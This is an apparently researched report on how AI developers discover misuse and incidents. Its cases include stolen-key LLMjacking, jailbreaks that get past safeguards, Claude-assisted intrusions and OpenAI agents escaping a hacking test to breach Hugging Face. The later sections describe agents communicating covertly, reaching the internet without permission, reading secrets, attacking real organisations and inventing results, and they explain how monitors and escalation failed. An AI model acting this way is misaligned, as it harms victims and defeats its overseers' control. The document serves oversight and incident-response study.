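The water utility's answer may be true without contradicting Gambit's report. The tax authority's denial carries more weight because the authority had searched its logs. But the search is weak evidence unless those logs were complete, and the recovered conversations include instructions to delete logs.

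OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the breach as real despite the denials. This adds little evidence that the breach happened, because an AI system wrote the entry's explanation and drew on the existing reports.

Nobody seems to have said publicly who told the agencies. Gambit delayed its technical report until April to give the affected parties more time to respond, which suggests that somebody had contacted at least some of them. In their reported statements, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned contacting any of them. Some agencies may have first heard of the intrusions from Bloomberg's request for comment.

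Some officials may already have known about the breach. The Mexican government had said in December that it was investigating breaches at several public institutions, and Gambit's press release said the breach was "already known" and only the method was new. No one has shown that the December investigation concerned the same attacker.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic found itself

A few months earlier, in mid-September 2025, Anthropic had detected a comparable operation without any reported help from outsiders. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002.

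The attackers had connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools and split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a way in, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

The operation's sustained activity exposed it. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which is faster than any human could type. The Mexican attacker was much less conspicuous. If the 1,088 recovered prompts are close to the full number, the attacker averaged about 22 a day over seven weeks, and many programmers send more than that. The difference partly excuses Anthropic for missing the Mexican campaign, though the content of the prompts still gave reason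 for suspicion.

Anthropic noticed the espionage itself, so it could investigate while the campaign was still going on. Over ten days it identified the group's accounts and banned each one as it found it. It also informed the authorities and, where it judged this appropriate, the organisations under attack. The instructions given to Claude presumably identified many of the targets, so Anthropic didn't have to wait for a victim to come forward. In the Mexican case, the attacker already had the data by the time Gambit contacted the companies, and the December prompts might have been deleted by then unless the companies had preserved them.

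Anthropic was also able to give its own account, in a 13-page report published in November, two months after the detection. The report included facts that a rival or a victim might not have known. For example, Claude had often exaggerated its findings and had sometimes invented data, such as passwords that didn't work.

But detection came too late for the handful of victims. Anthropic didn't say when the group started, so even in this case outsiders can't calculate the detection gap.

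The publication met with scepticism. Live Science reported in a headline that experts were "divided" over the claim that this was the world's first AI-powered cyberattack. Anthropic had given other security teams little to check. It named no victims and listed none of the attackers' internet addresses, domains or files, which defenders could have searched for in their own networks. It also blamed the Chinese state without setting out its evidence. There are decent reasons for some of this, since victims may not want publicity and an investigator may not want to reveal how it identified a spy. But outsiders had to take the word of a company that was arguing in the same document that defenders need Claude.

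Anthropic's September 2026 publication was better in this respect, with attackers' addresses and domains for several of the groups it described.

Anthropic has also tried to learn which accounts deserve attention. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, although GTG-1002 used only 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. The strongest warning sign was lateral movement, in which an intruder moves between computers inside a network. Only 54 accounts had used Claude for it. The Mexican attacker's tools, some of which Dragos examined, included programs for lateral movement, so Anthropic may now have a better chance of catching a similar campaign. Guru and colleagues write that automated safeguards and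 Anthropic's investigators identified the accounts, but they don't say how many of those investigations began with a tip from outside. That number would help show how much Anthropic depends on firms like Gambit.

### How far to trust a firm that wants attention

Gambit had obvious reasons to emphasise the importance of its discovery. Few people had heard of the company before that day, and it sells software that helps organisations recover from attacks. Its press release called the Mexican case "one of the largest and most consequential government breaches ever recorded". Gambit concluded that organisations can't block every attack and must be able to recover, which is also the argument it uses to sell its software.

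This is a good reason to distrust Gambit's adjectives, and perhaps its choice of the largest available numbers, but not to think it made up the conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI could check them against their own records, and a fabrication would have ruined a young security firm on its first day in public. Both companies banned accounts, and Anthropic accepted that someone had got past Claude's safeguards.

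Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial equipment, provides some further support. Gambit asked it to examine the attack on the Monterrey water utility, and its analysts went through more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts that the attacker had generated with AI. They concluded that the attacker had seriously compromised the utility's office network, then tried and failed to guess the password to a system connected to its industrial controls. Dragos also warned against hype about AI attacks on infrastructure and found nothing novel in the techniques, which suggests it was not just amplifying a partner's publicity. However, Gambit supplied the files, so Dragos could confirm their contents better than their origin.

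The amount of stolen data is harder to verify because part of the evidence is an AI model's own account of its actions, and Anthropic had found in the espionage case that Claude's accounts could be false. Gambit seems to understand this problem. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026), which describes a later campaign, distinguishes between the stolen data and tools that Sela's team found, the compromises it checked on live websites, and the logs and claims that the AI produced.

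The evidence that someone misused Claude against Mexican government systems is strong, because Anthropic confirmed the misuse. The evidence for the intrusion at the water utility is also good. Support for the figure of 195 million identities comes mainly from Gambit's own statements. The tax authority could test the figure by comparing a sample of the recovered files with its registers, but neither the authority nor Gambit appears to have published such a comparison.

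## Use the developer cannot watch: stolen keys, unlogged accounts and downloadable models

Anthropic could check Gambit's story about Mexico because the attacker used accounts that Anthropic could look up and ban. Other outside reports give a developer much less to check. The person being reported may have reached the model through a cloud company with someone else's key, or from a customer account whose prompts the developer doesn't keep. They may have downloaded the model and run it themselves.

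### A stolen key on Amazon Bedrock

From February 2024, the security company Permiso repeatedly saw thieves use its clients' AWS keys to run AI models on Bedrock at the clients' expense. The keys had usually been exposed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. None of the clients had turned on invocation logging, which records prompts and replies, so Permiso couldn't tell what the thieves wanted the models for.

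In June, Permiso set up a decoy AWS account with this logging turned on, and on 25 June it put the account's key in a file on GitHub. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes what happened next.

Strangers tried the key on Bedrock within minutes. AWS's automated systems spotted the exposed key the same day, and AWS emailed Permiso to suggest how to fix the problem. Permiso left the key working because it wanted to watch. Over the next six weeks, people on 12 networks tried to use Bedrock with it. On 1 August, AWS noticed the exposed key again and applied a quarantine policy, which stops a compromised key from using certain services but did not block Bedrock.

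Traffic jumped on 5 August. Over two days Permiso recorded more than 75,000 successful requests, almost all from one internet address in Moldova. AWS blocked the account's use of Bedrock about 35 hours after the jump, and about 42 days after someone first misused the key.

The prompts came from a role-playing chat service whose customers were mostly having sexual conversations with AI characters. A small share of the conversations involved child sexual exploitation. The operator used common jailbreaks to get past the model's safeguards. Permiso's Ian Ahl told Krebs on Security (2024) that subscribers pay the operator, who bills their prompts to someone else's account. Permiso found circumstantial links to one website but couldn't establish who ran the service.

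An AWS spokesperson told SC Media that the researchers had "deliberately disregarded security best practices". This is a fair point about the 42 days, since a real customer who read the email on 25 June could have disabled the key that afternoon. But it does little to explain why the quarantine left out Bedrock, which thieves had been abusing at Permiso's clients for months. The Stack reported Ahl as saying that AWS's restrictions "did nothing to stop the attackers" from using Bedrock. AWS added Bedrock to the quarantine on 2 October, although it maintained that the service was working as designed.

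Anthropic seems to have learned of the abuse last. Thieves used its models more than any others on Bedrock, but AWS ran the service and dealt with the account holder. Permiso contacted Anthropic on 15 August, met its staff that day and handed over the full logs from 5 August onwards. If that was the first Anthropic had heard of this use, the detection gap was 51 days, including nine days after the use had ended.

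Anthropic couldn't have disabled an AWS key, but it could work on its model's weaknesses. On 3 September it confirmed to Permiso that it knew of the jailbreaks and was trying to fix them. The outside report was still useful because it gave Anthropic a large set of real jailbroken conversations that it probably couldn't have obtained otherwise.

Few victims will have such a set of transcripts to hand over. Permiso found that oai-reverse-proxy, a popular program for sharing access to models, checks by default whether a key's account has invocation logging on, and doesn't use the key if it does. Thieves who keep this setting therefore end up using accounts whose owners have no transcripts, and Permiso recorded only people who had not taken that precaution.

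### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft uncovered a similar theft on its own service. In late July 2024, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), it discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to generate prohibited images with OpenAI's models. It then investigated and found that thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Nothing in the complaint suggests that a customer or any other outsider had alerted Microsoft.

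Microsoft was in a better position than Anthropic had been with Permiso's key, because it ran the service through which the thieves used the models. It filtered prompts and images for harmful content, looked for patterns of abuse and by default kept prompts for up to 30 days. It kept no prompts for customers allowed to turn off abuse monitoring, so the same theft from one of them would have left it with far less evidence.

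The thieves made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities, which presumably helped Microsoft find them. But Microsoft also traced three users who had got in with stolen keys and didn't appear to have made anything prohibited, so a filter for harmful images would have missed them.

The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had turned the stolen keys into a product. One member wrote de3u, a simple interface for people who couldn't write their own code. It sent each request through oai-reverse-proxy, the program Permiso had also found, which attached a stolen key and passed the request to Microsoft. De3u also told users when Microsoft's filters had rejected a prompt, which helped them work out how to evade them.

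CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft sued ten unnamed people on 19 December 2024. The federal court in Virginia let the company seize a website the group relied on. The public learned of the thefts when the court unsealed the case in January, more than five months after Microsoft did. Masada wrote at the time, in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, that Microsoft had revoked the group's access upon discovery, but he gave no date.

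On 27 February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who it believed lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

The lawsuit gave Microsoft new information. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how suspected members of the group wrote to the company's lawyers to blame one another. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users. The writers had reasons to shift the blame, but Microsoft could check their claims against its own records. The lawsuit also led people in the group's channels to post the lawyers' personal details and photographs.

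It's less clear whether anyone was punished. Microsoft's list of its cases, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, includes arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for members of other groups. For Storm-2139, it records the seizure and the lost revenue but no arrest or judgment. The suit probably did more to break up one service and identify its operators than to deter others from starting similar ones.

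### The resale market in 2026

Thieves have become quicker at using stolen keys. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) recorded the theft of 53 decoy AWS credentials from fake web servers in August and September 2026. The thief's script looked for files that might hold OpenAI or Anthropic keys and disguised its requests as visits from AI companies' web crawlers. It tried the stolen credentials on Bedrock within ten seconds. Thieves took minutes to use Permiso's key, but they first had to find it on GitHub, so the two times aren't strictly comparable. In either case, a warning email would reach the customer too late to prevent the first use.

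Evidence from other decoys suggests that the trade is large. Cohen and Fogel (2026) report in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* that their company's decoy AI systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign whose operators resold the access they gained. Each session is an attempt on a decoy, so the total provides little evidence of how many real customers lost money.

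Mandiant's investigators have seen some of those losses. The newest major report on LLMjacking, the theft of access to a large language model that someone else pays for, is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November. According to *LLMjacking* (David, 2026), Google found victims with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some whose losses reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. A service called Jet Night sold an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month, and Google believes the service ran on stolen keys.

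*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an automated hacking tool sold on criminal forums. An investigator who traces such an attack to a key will find an innocent company's name on the account.

Cheap access doesn't always come from a stolen key. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a shadow market that serves, among others, researchers who can't afford the official price or live where the developer doesn't sell. Developers' terms forbid reselling keys, so this use is unauthorised even if the seller pays the developer. As the paper's title suggests, sellers may also lie about which model they supply, so a buyer who reports harmful output from "Claude" to Anthropic may have used another company's model.

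### Who has to act on a stolen key

Contracts leave much of the risk with the customer. Under Microsoft's customer agreement, the customer is responsible for any use of the service that breaks the terms. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* warns that the holder of a compromised account would have to pay for what the thief uses. This is partly reasonable, because only the customer can keep its keys out of public code. But the cloud provider can see a sudden surge in use as it happens, when the customer may not be watching.

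| Party | What it usually has | What it can do after an outside report |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The key, the bill and any prompt logs it has turned on | Disable the key, save the logs and say which requests were its own |
| Cloud provider | Account records, network addresses and usage figures, and sometimes prompts | Block the key, look for other keys used from the same address, warn their owners and go to court |
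| Developer of the model | The model and its safeguards, but often no customer records | Pass the report on, fix the jailbreaks and ask the provider to search for similar use |

A developer that sells access directly has the cloud provider's duties as well as its own. When it sells through a cloud company, it should forward any report of a stolen key to that company within the hour, because every hour of delay can cost the customer thousands of dollars. It should also ask the company for the outcome so that it can tell the journalist or researcher who called whether the use has stopped.

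The provider's duty made the most difference in Permiso's experiment. AWS knew on the first day that the key was public, and automatically blocking its access to Bedrock then would have prevented all 75,000 requests. A block can break a legitimate customer's product, so a provider could instead limit an exposed key to its normal volume of use until the owner replies. If the customer had never used Bedrock, the provider could block access to it completely without causing the customer any loss.

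### Monitoring without keeping the prompts

A stolen key is harder to investigate when the customer has arranged for its prompts not to be kept. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule in June 2026, banks and other regulated customers objected that they couldn't put sensitive information into a model on those terms. Around the start of September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a compromise. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) describes it as a retreat after pushback from customers.

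The system stores prompts, but a customer can keep them in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked the customer's credentials.

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, nobody at Anthropic reads the alerts customers receive. Customers can separately choose to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review.

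Relying on the customer should work well against stolen keys. The customer is the victim, wants the theft to stop and can disable the key. It also knows whether odd requests at 3 a.m. came from its own engineers. The approach is weaker when someone senior at the customer is responsible for the misuse, or when the security team has more alerts than it can read, because Anthropic would then be relying on an organisation that had failed to act.

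Anthropic may also be unable to verify an outside report when only the customer stores the prompts. Suppose a reporter sends Anthropic six-week-old screenshots of someone at a bank using Claude to plan an attack. Anthropic may be able to match the screenshots to the bank's account, but it has to ask the bank to search the stored prompts. If the bank finds them, it can work out who wrote them and what else that person asked. If it finds nothing, the screenshots may be forged, the bank may have searched badly, or the records may have expired. Anthropic couldn't tell which, because it would have no copy of the prompts.

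The absence of an alert wouldn't settle the matter either, because the automated systems may have examined the requests and missed the danger. Anthropic could improve the systems and run them again on the old traffic, but only if the traffic still exists and the customer agrees. In its announcement, Anthropic didn't say how long the rolling window is, or whether a customer must preserve records after an outside report.

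Anthropic could deal with part of this by contract, requiring the customer to freeze the relevant records within a few hours of a request, name a person who answers at weekends, and let an independent examiner search the records if the two companies disagree. A bank might well accept an examiner it had already cleared to see confidential material. These measures would not recover prompts that had expired before the reporter called.

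The changeover leaves a larger gap. Anthropic planned to introduce the safeguards in phases and make them broadly available in the autumn of 2026. If a customer with the temporary zero-retention option misuses a model in the meantime and an outsider reports it later, neither the new system nor the 30-day rule will have preserved the conversation.

### A downloaded model: Llama and ChatBIT

The developer of an open-weight model may have no customer to ask about how it is used. In June 2024, Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use that they had built on Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. Some of them worked at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. Reuters reported on the paper about five months later, on 1 November, in a story carried by Daily Maverick (2024).

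The researchers had further trained an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 military dialogues, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. They reported that it reached about 90% of GPT-4's ability, when GPT-4 was one of OpenAI's best models. That figure seems high for such a small model and may reflect the questions they chose. They wrote that ChatBIT could later help with intelligence analysis, strategic planning, training and command decisions. The paper is good evidence that they built the model, but not that any military unit used it.

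Llama's acceptable use policy banned military uses and espionage, GZERO Media noted. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that "any use of our models by the People's Liberation Army is unauthorized". A Meta spokesperson also called the role of a single, outdated version of Llama "irrelevant" given how much China was investing in AI. The Ghanaian Times printed both replies.

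Montgomery addressed whether the researchers had permission, which Meta could decide from its own terms. The spokesperson argued that their work hardly mattered. Meta couldn't know this, because it could read the paper but couldn't see how many copies of ChatBIT existed, who was running them or what they were asking. The claim may have been right about the balance of power between two countries, but it was also convenient for Meta, which wanted to keep releasing its models.

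Meta also couldn't stop the use, because a downloaded model runs without any contact with its developer. Withdrawing the licence would have changed the researchers' legal position, but their copy of the model would still have worked. Deleting Llama from Meta's website wouldn't have removed the copies that people already had.

A licence can still help by making clear to law-abiding companies what they may not build and by giving Meta grounds to sue a user it can identify and bring before a court. Meta could also ask websites that distribute a forbidden version to take it down. But enforcement depends heavily on location. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft could seize a website because a court in Virginia had power over it. A Chinese military institute running a model on its own machines is largely beyond that kind of order. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, likewise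 concluded that enforcing Llama's ban on military use remained difficult.

After such a report, the developer can probably help most by establishing what the outsider has found. It can compare the published method with its own model's design and, if someone obtains a copy of the new model, test whether the parameters derive from those of its own model. It can share the results with governments and other developers. It can also decide whether to release its next model in the same way, since it can't deny anyone access to a model after such a release.

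Within days of the Reuters story, Meta announced that it would let US government agencies and their contractors use Llama for defence and national security. Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta’s AI Technology for Military Purposes* reported this change alongside the ChatBIT case. Meta kept its general ban on military use, and in July 2025 RSIS still described Llama 3's policy as prohibiting military applications.

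The exception made permission depend on who used the model as well as what they used it for. An American contractor could now have Meta's approval for intelligence work that remained forbidden to a Chinese institute. The policy is coherent, and many governments would prefer it to a complete ban, but a downloaded model cannot check who is running it. Meta would still need an outsider, or the users themselves, to reveal whether they had permission.

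## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: the victim publishes first

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. No outside user was involved, and nobody at OpenAI had asked the models to attack a real company. OpenAI later published the times of its internal alerts, so readers can see unusually clearly how a developer handles warnings.

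Unlike Meta, which couldn't see what people did with their copies of Llama, OpenAI ran these models itself and kept records of their activity. Even so, Hugging Face found the intrusion, stopped it on its own network and told the public before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

### What OpenAI knew on each date

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. "Agents" here means models that work through a task on their own, using tools such as a command line.

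| Date | What happened | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside OpenAI's research network | Agents in a hacking test were responsible. On-call staff let the test continue. |
| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of an internal software server | Agents had taken administrator control of the server. Staff rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July. |
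| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing about this intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it | One of its suppliers had had a break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected | No more than the day before |
| 19 July | A third alert concerned OpenAI's own systems | Its agents were attacking its internal network |
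| 20 July | The two companies compared stolen credentials | Its models had probably attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | |

Some commentators give other dates. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts the customer enquiry on 16 July, relying on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, starts the attack on 9 July. According to the technical report, the agents spent that day breaking into a program that a customer of another company, Modal, had left open to the internet. They used it as a base to attack Hugging Face two days later, so the disagreement over the start date is mostly about whether the earlier break-in counts as part of the attack.

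The detection gap was nine days, from 11 to 20 July, going by the technical report's dates. Hugging Face's website carried a public account of the attack for the last four of those days. OpenAI then gave its first public account within a day of making the connection.

The intervals before the intrusion look worse for OpenAI. The first alert came 14 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and the second six days before. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, an internal team had already seen an agent exchanging messages with other agents through the software server, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.

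Hugging Face removed the agents from its own network, but only OpenAI could turn them off and stop them from trying other targets. OpenAI was still running the hacking test on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. It blocked the test completely on 20 July and stopped all work with the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

### Why the early alerts went no further

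On 27 June, responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that agents were using the software server as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

Their decision is partly understandable. A model taking a hacking test is supposed to attack things, so the scanning had an innocent explanation, as a hired security tester's prompts do. But that didn't explain the message board, because OpenAI hadn't intended agents in separate runs to communicate, and the responders knew they were communicating.

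The alert of 5 July led to a much bigger response. Staff took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. They seem to have treated the problem mainly as a vulnerable server, which these steps dealt with, but the agents that had found the flaw were free to look for another. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

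OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board at that time, or understand why communication between agents mattered. But on-call staff had found the board eight days before the second alert, and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI also wrote that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Security staff look for intruders, while researchers are used to models cheating on tests, so each group may have thought the other was responsible for the problem.

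Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which understates what an earlier response could have achieved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking the same kind of hacking test, so pausing those tests on 27 June until somebody understood the message board would probably have prevented the July intrusion. It might not have prevented a similar one later, since the main model had learned in training to get around obstacles.

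### How the companies made the match

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a system of AI agents that had carried out thousands of actions over a weekend. The company's own AI-assisted monitoring had detected the attack, but the company didn't know whose model was behind it, or whether the attacker had defeated the safeguards of a commercial model or was running an open-weight one.

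The safeguards of commercial models also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. Outsiders investigating misuse of one company's model may therefore be unable to use another company's model unless they have arranged special access beforehand.

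OpenAI's enquiry on 17 July was sensible for a customer. As a developer, OpenAI also had reason to ask whether the attacker might be one of its own models. Hugging Face had just described AI agents breaking into its systems, and OpenAI had found its own agents in control of an internal server 12 days earlier. The technical report gives no sign that anyone connected the two incidents.

The alert that led to the answer came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual account activity around the same software server. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained full control of one of the machines the server ran on.

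OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in some of the files that the agents had stored in a stranger's account on another company's service. On 20 July the responders contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after its systems were broken into.

A shared credential was good evidence but not proof, because the agents had found some Hugging Face logins on public web pages, where someone else could have found them too. Hugging Face then told OpenAI that its investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's software server and the same stranger's account. Together, these matches made coincidence implausible.

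Nobody has said when Hugging Face first noticed the server's name in its records. If it already had the name on 17 July, the companies could have made the match that day by exchanging the addresses and accounts each had seen. OpenAI would then have had two days to stop the test before its agents broke into its own systems.

### From the first post to the technical report

In its post of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) accepted that its models were responsible, named one of them as GPT-5.6 Sol and outlined how the attack worked. It credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's own systems. Publishing these details a day after the match helped other companies check whether they had a similar problem.

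One sentence in the post wrongly suggested that OpenAI had caught the Hugging Face intrusion by itself. After describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Its staff had actually caught the agents attacking OpenAI's own systems six days after that intrusion ended, and the technical report treats the two as separate. The post didn't mention the enquiry of 17 July or explain that Hugging Face's answers had completed the match.

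The post also gave no dates for the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed what data its models had reached or how long they had had access. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a round table two days after the post because the investigation was continuing.

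On 28 July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post. It disclosed that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It also explained that it had never meant to release the second model, which the original post had called "pre-release". Forlini compared the update unfavourably with the 23-page account that Hugging Face had published the day before, and noted that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed when it realised that its models were responsible. OpenAI had known that date for eight days and could have published it without further investigation, although doing so would have drawn attention to the days before it.

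The technical report, published 36 days after the first post, finally gave the date. Its 38 pages include a table of events timed to the minute, and it is far more detailed than anything Anthropic has published about the Discord group or either company has published about Mexico. It includes facts that embarrass OpenAI, such as the decision to let the test continue on 27 June, which makes the rest easier to believe.

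Outsiders have checked only parts of OpenAI's account. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was working with OpenAI's outside lawyers. OpenAI also gave access to METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Both were to publish their own findings, but OpenAI asked them to assess how the models behaved, so their work wouldn't necessarily test its account of which employees saw which alerts. OpenAI was still reviewing that part of the incident when the technical report came out.

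Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reported in September that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, had found evidence that OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event in its technical report. OpenAI had described an agent using an exposed login to look for a file, but researchers who reviewed the new evidence thought the activity went further and looked like a search for weaknesses. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found any sign that the activity was part of the July intrusion.

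Wiedermann-Moeller argued that catching this behaviour in May could have prevented the July attack. That may be right, but OpenAI's staff saw related behaviour in May and June and let the work continue, so they might have done the same after another alert.

Reuters also reported a clearer example of discovery by outsiders. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's agents had carried out malicious activity on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and that employees realised this only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it. The sources are anonymous, but OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents involving its agents only after outsiders reported them publicly. The technical report is therefore a poor guide to how many incidents there were, although it describes one of them well.

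Sabin reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents. European regulators later made their own inquiries.

### The changes OpenAI promised

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing plan for safety incidents. OpenAI was still developing many parts of the procedure when it published the technical report. The table lists the main changes alongside the events of June and July.

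| Promised change | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Written triggers for escalation, including unauthorised communication between agents | On-call staff would have had to pass on what they found on 27 June |
| Round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts, with a pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | The test might have stopped by about 13:00 on 19 July, before the agents read the 956 secrets |
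| Clear authority to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart | Somebody would have had to answer for the restart on 7 July |
| Tools that can stop every test of a given kind at once | Responders could have shut down all the ExploitGym runs together |

The 30-minute rule is probably the most useful of these. In June, the test continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity whenever they are unsure.

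The rule's weakness is that staff will be tempted to call alerts false, because a pause interrupts expensive research. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, which left the tasks in use for longer. OpenAI could guard against this by having a second person review a sample of dismissed alerts.

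OpenAI is also extending its automated monitoring of the reasoning that models write as they work. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after it learned what the attack looked like. Anthropic tried comparable monitors on its own incidents, and they missed the most serious one. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor's assessment relied on that reasoning.

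The plan provides for notifying affected parties "where appropriate" but sets no deadline. It also doesn't appear to include checking newly published attacks against OpenAI's own logs. After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI could have started such a check by searching the records of recent tests for "Hugging Face".

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to run a check of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's post, the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It told Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests, and tried to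 contact the three victims on 27 July. It published its findings on 30 July.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic noticed it. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published. In the most serious case, Claude had extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. If Anthropic hadn't gone looking, these organisations might never have known to change their passwords.

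One outsider, the public Python software registry PyPI, had caught part of an attack without knowing who was behind it. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the registry. PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic had a transcript, but nobody had read it.

Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but more often it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It acknowledged that its security work had especially neglected tests run by third parties. Sampling can reveal a common problem, but it will easily miss three incidents among 141,006 runs.

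The July search also missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. To save time, Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set, which contained the break-in, in August while gathering material for METR. Infosecurity Magazine dates the announcement to 9 September.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. Finding all four is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew what they looked like, so the search may be less reliable for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

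Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it had written that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, after further experiments, it had concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic was right to publish before it understood the cause, since the victims needed to know quickly, but it would have done better to report what had happened and explain why later.

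### The logs that Anthropic withheld

The 22 members of Congress who wrote to Anthropic in August asked it to publish the logs of the incidents by the 24th. Anthropic replied that day but did not include the logs. In a second letter, on 2 September, Representative Greg Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient".

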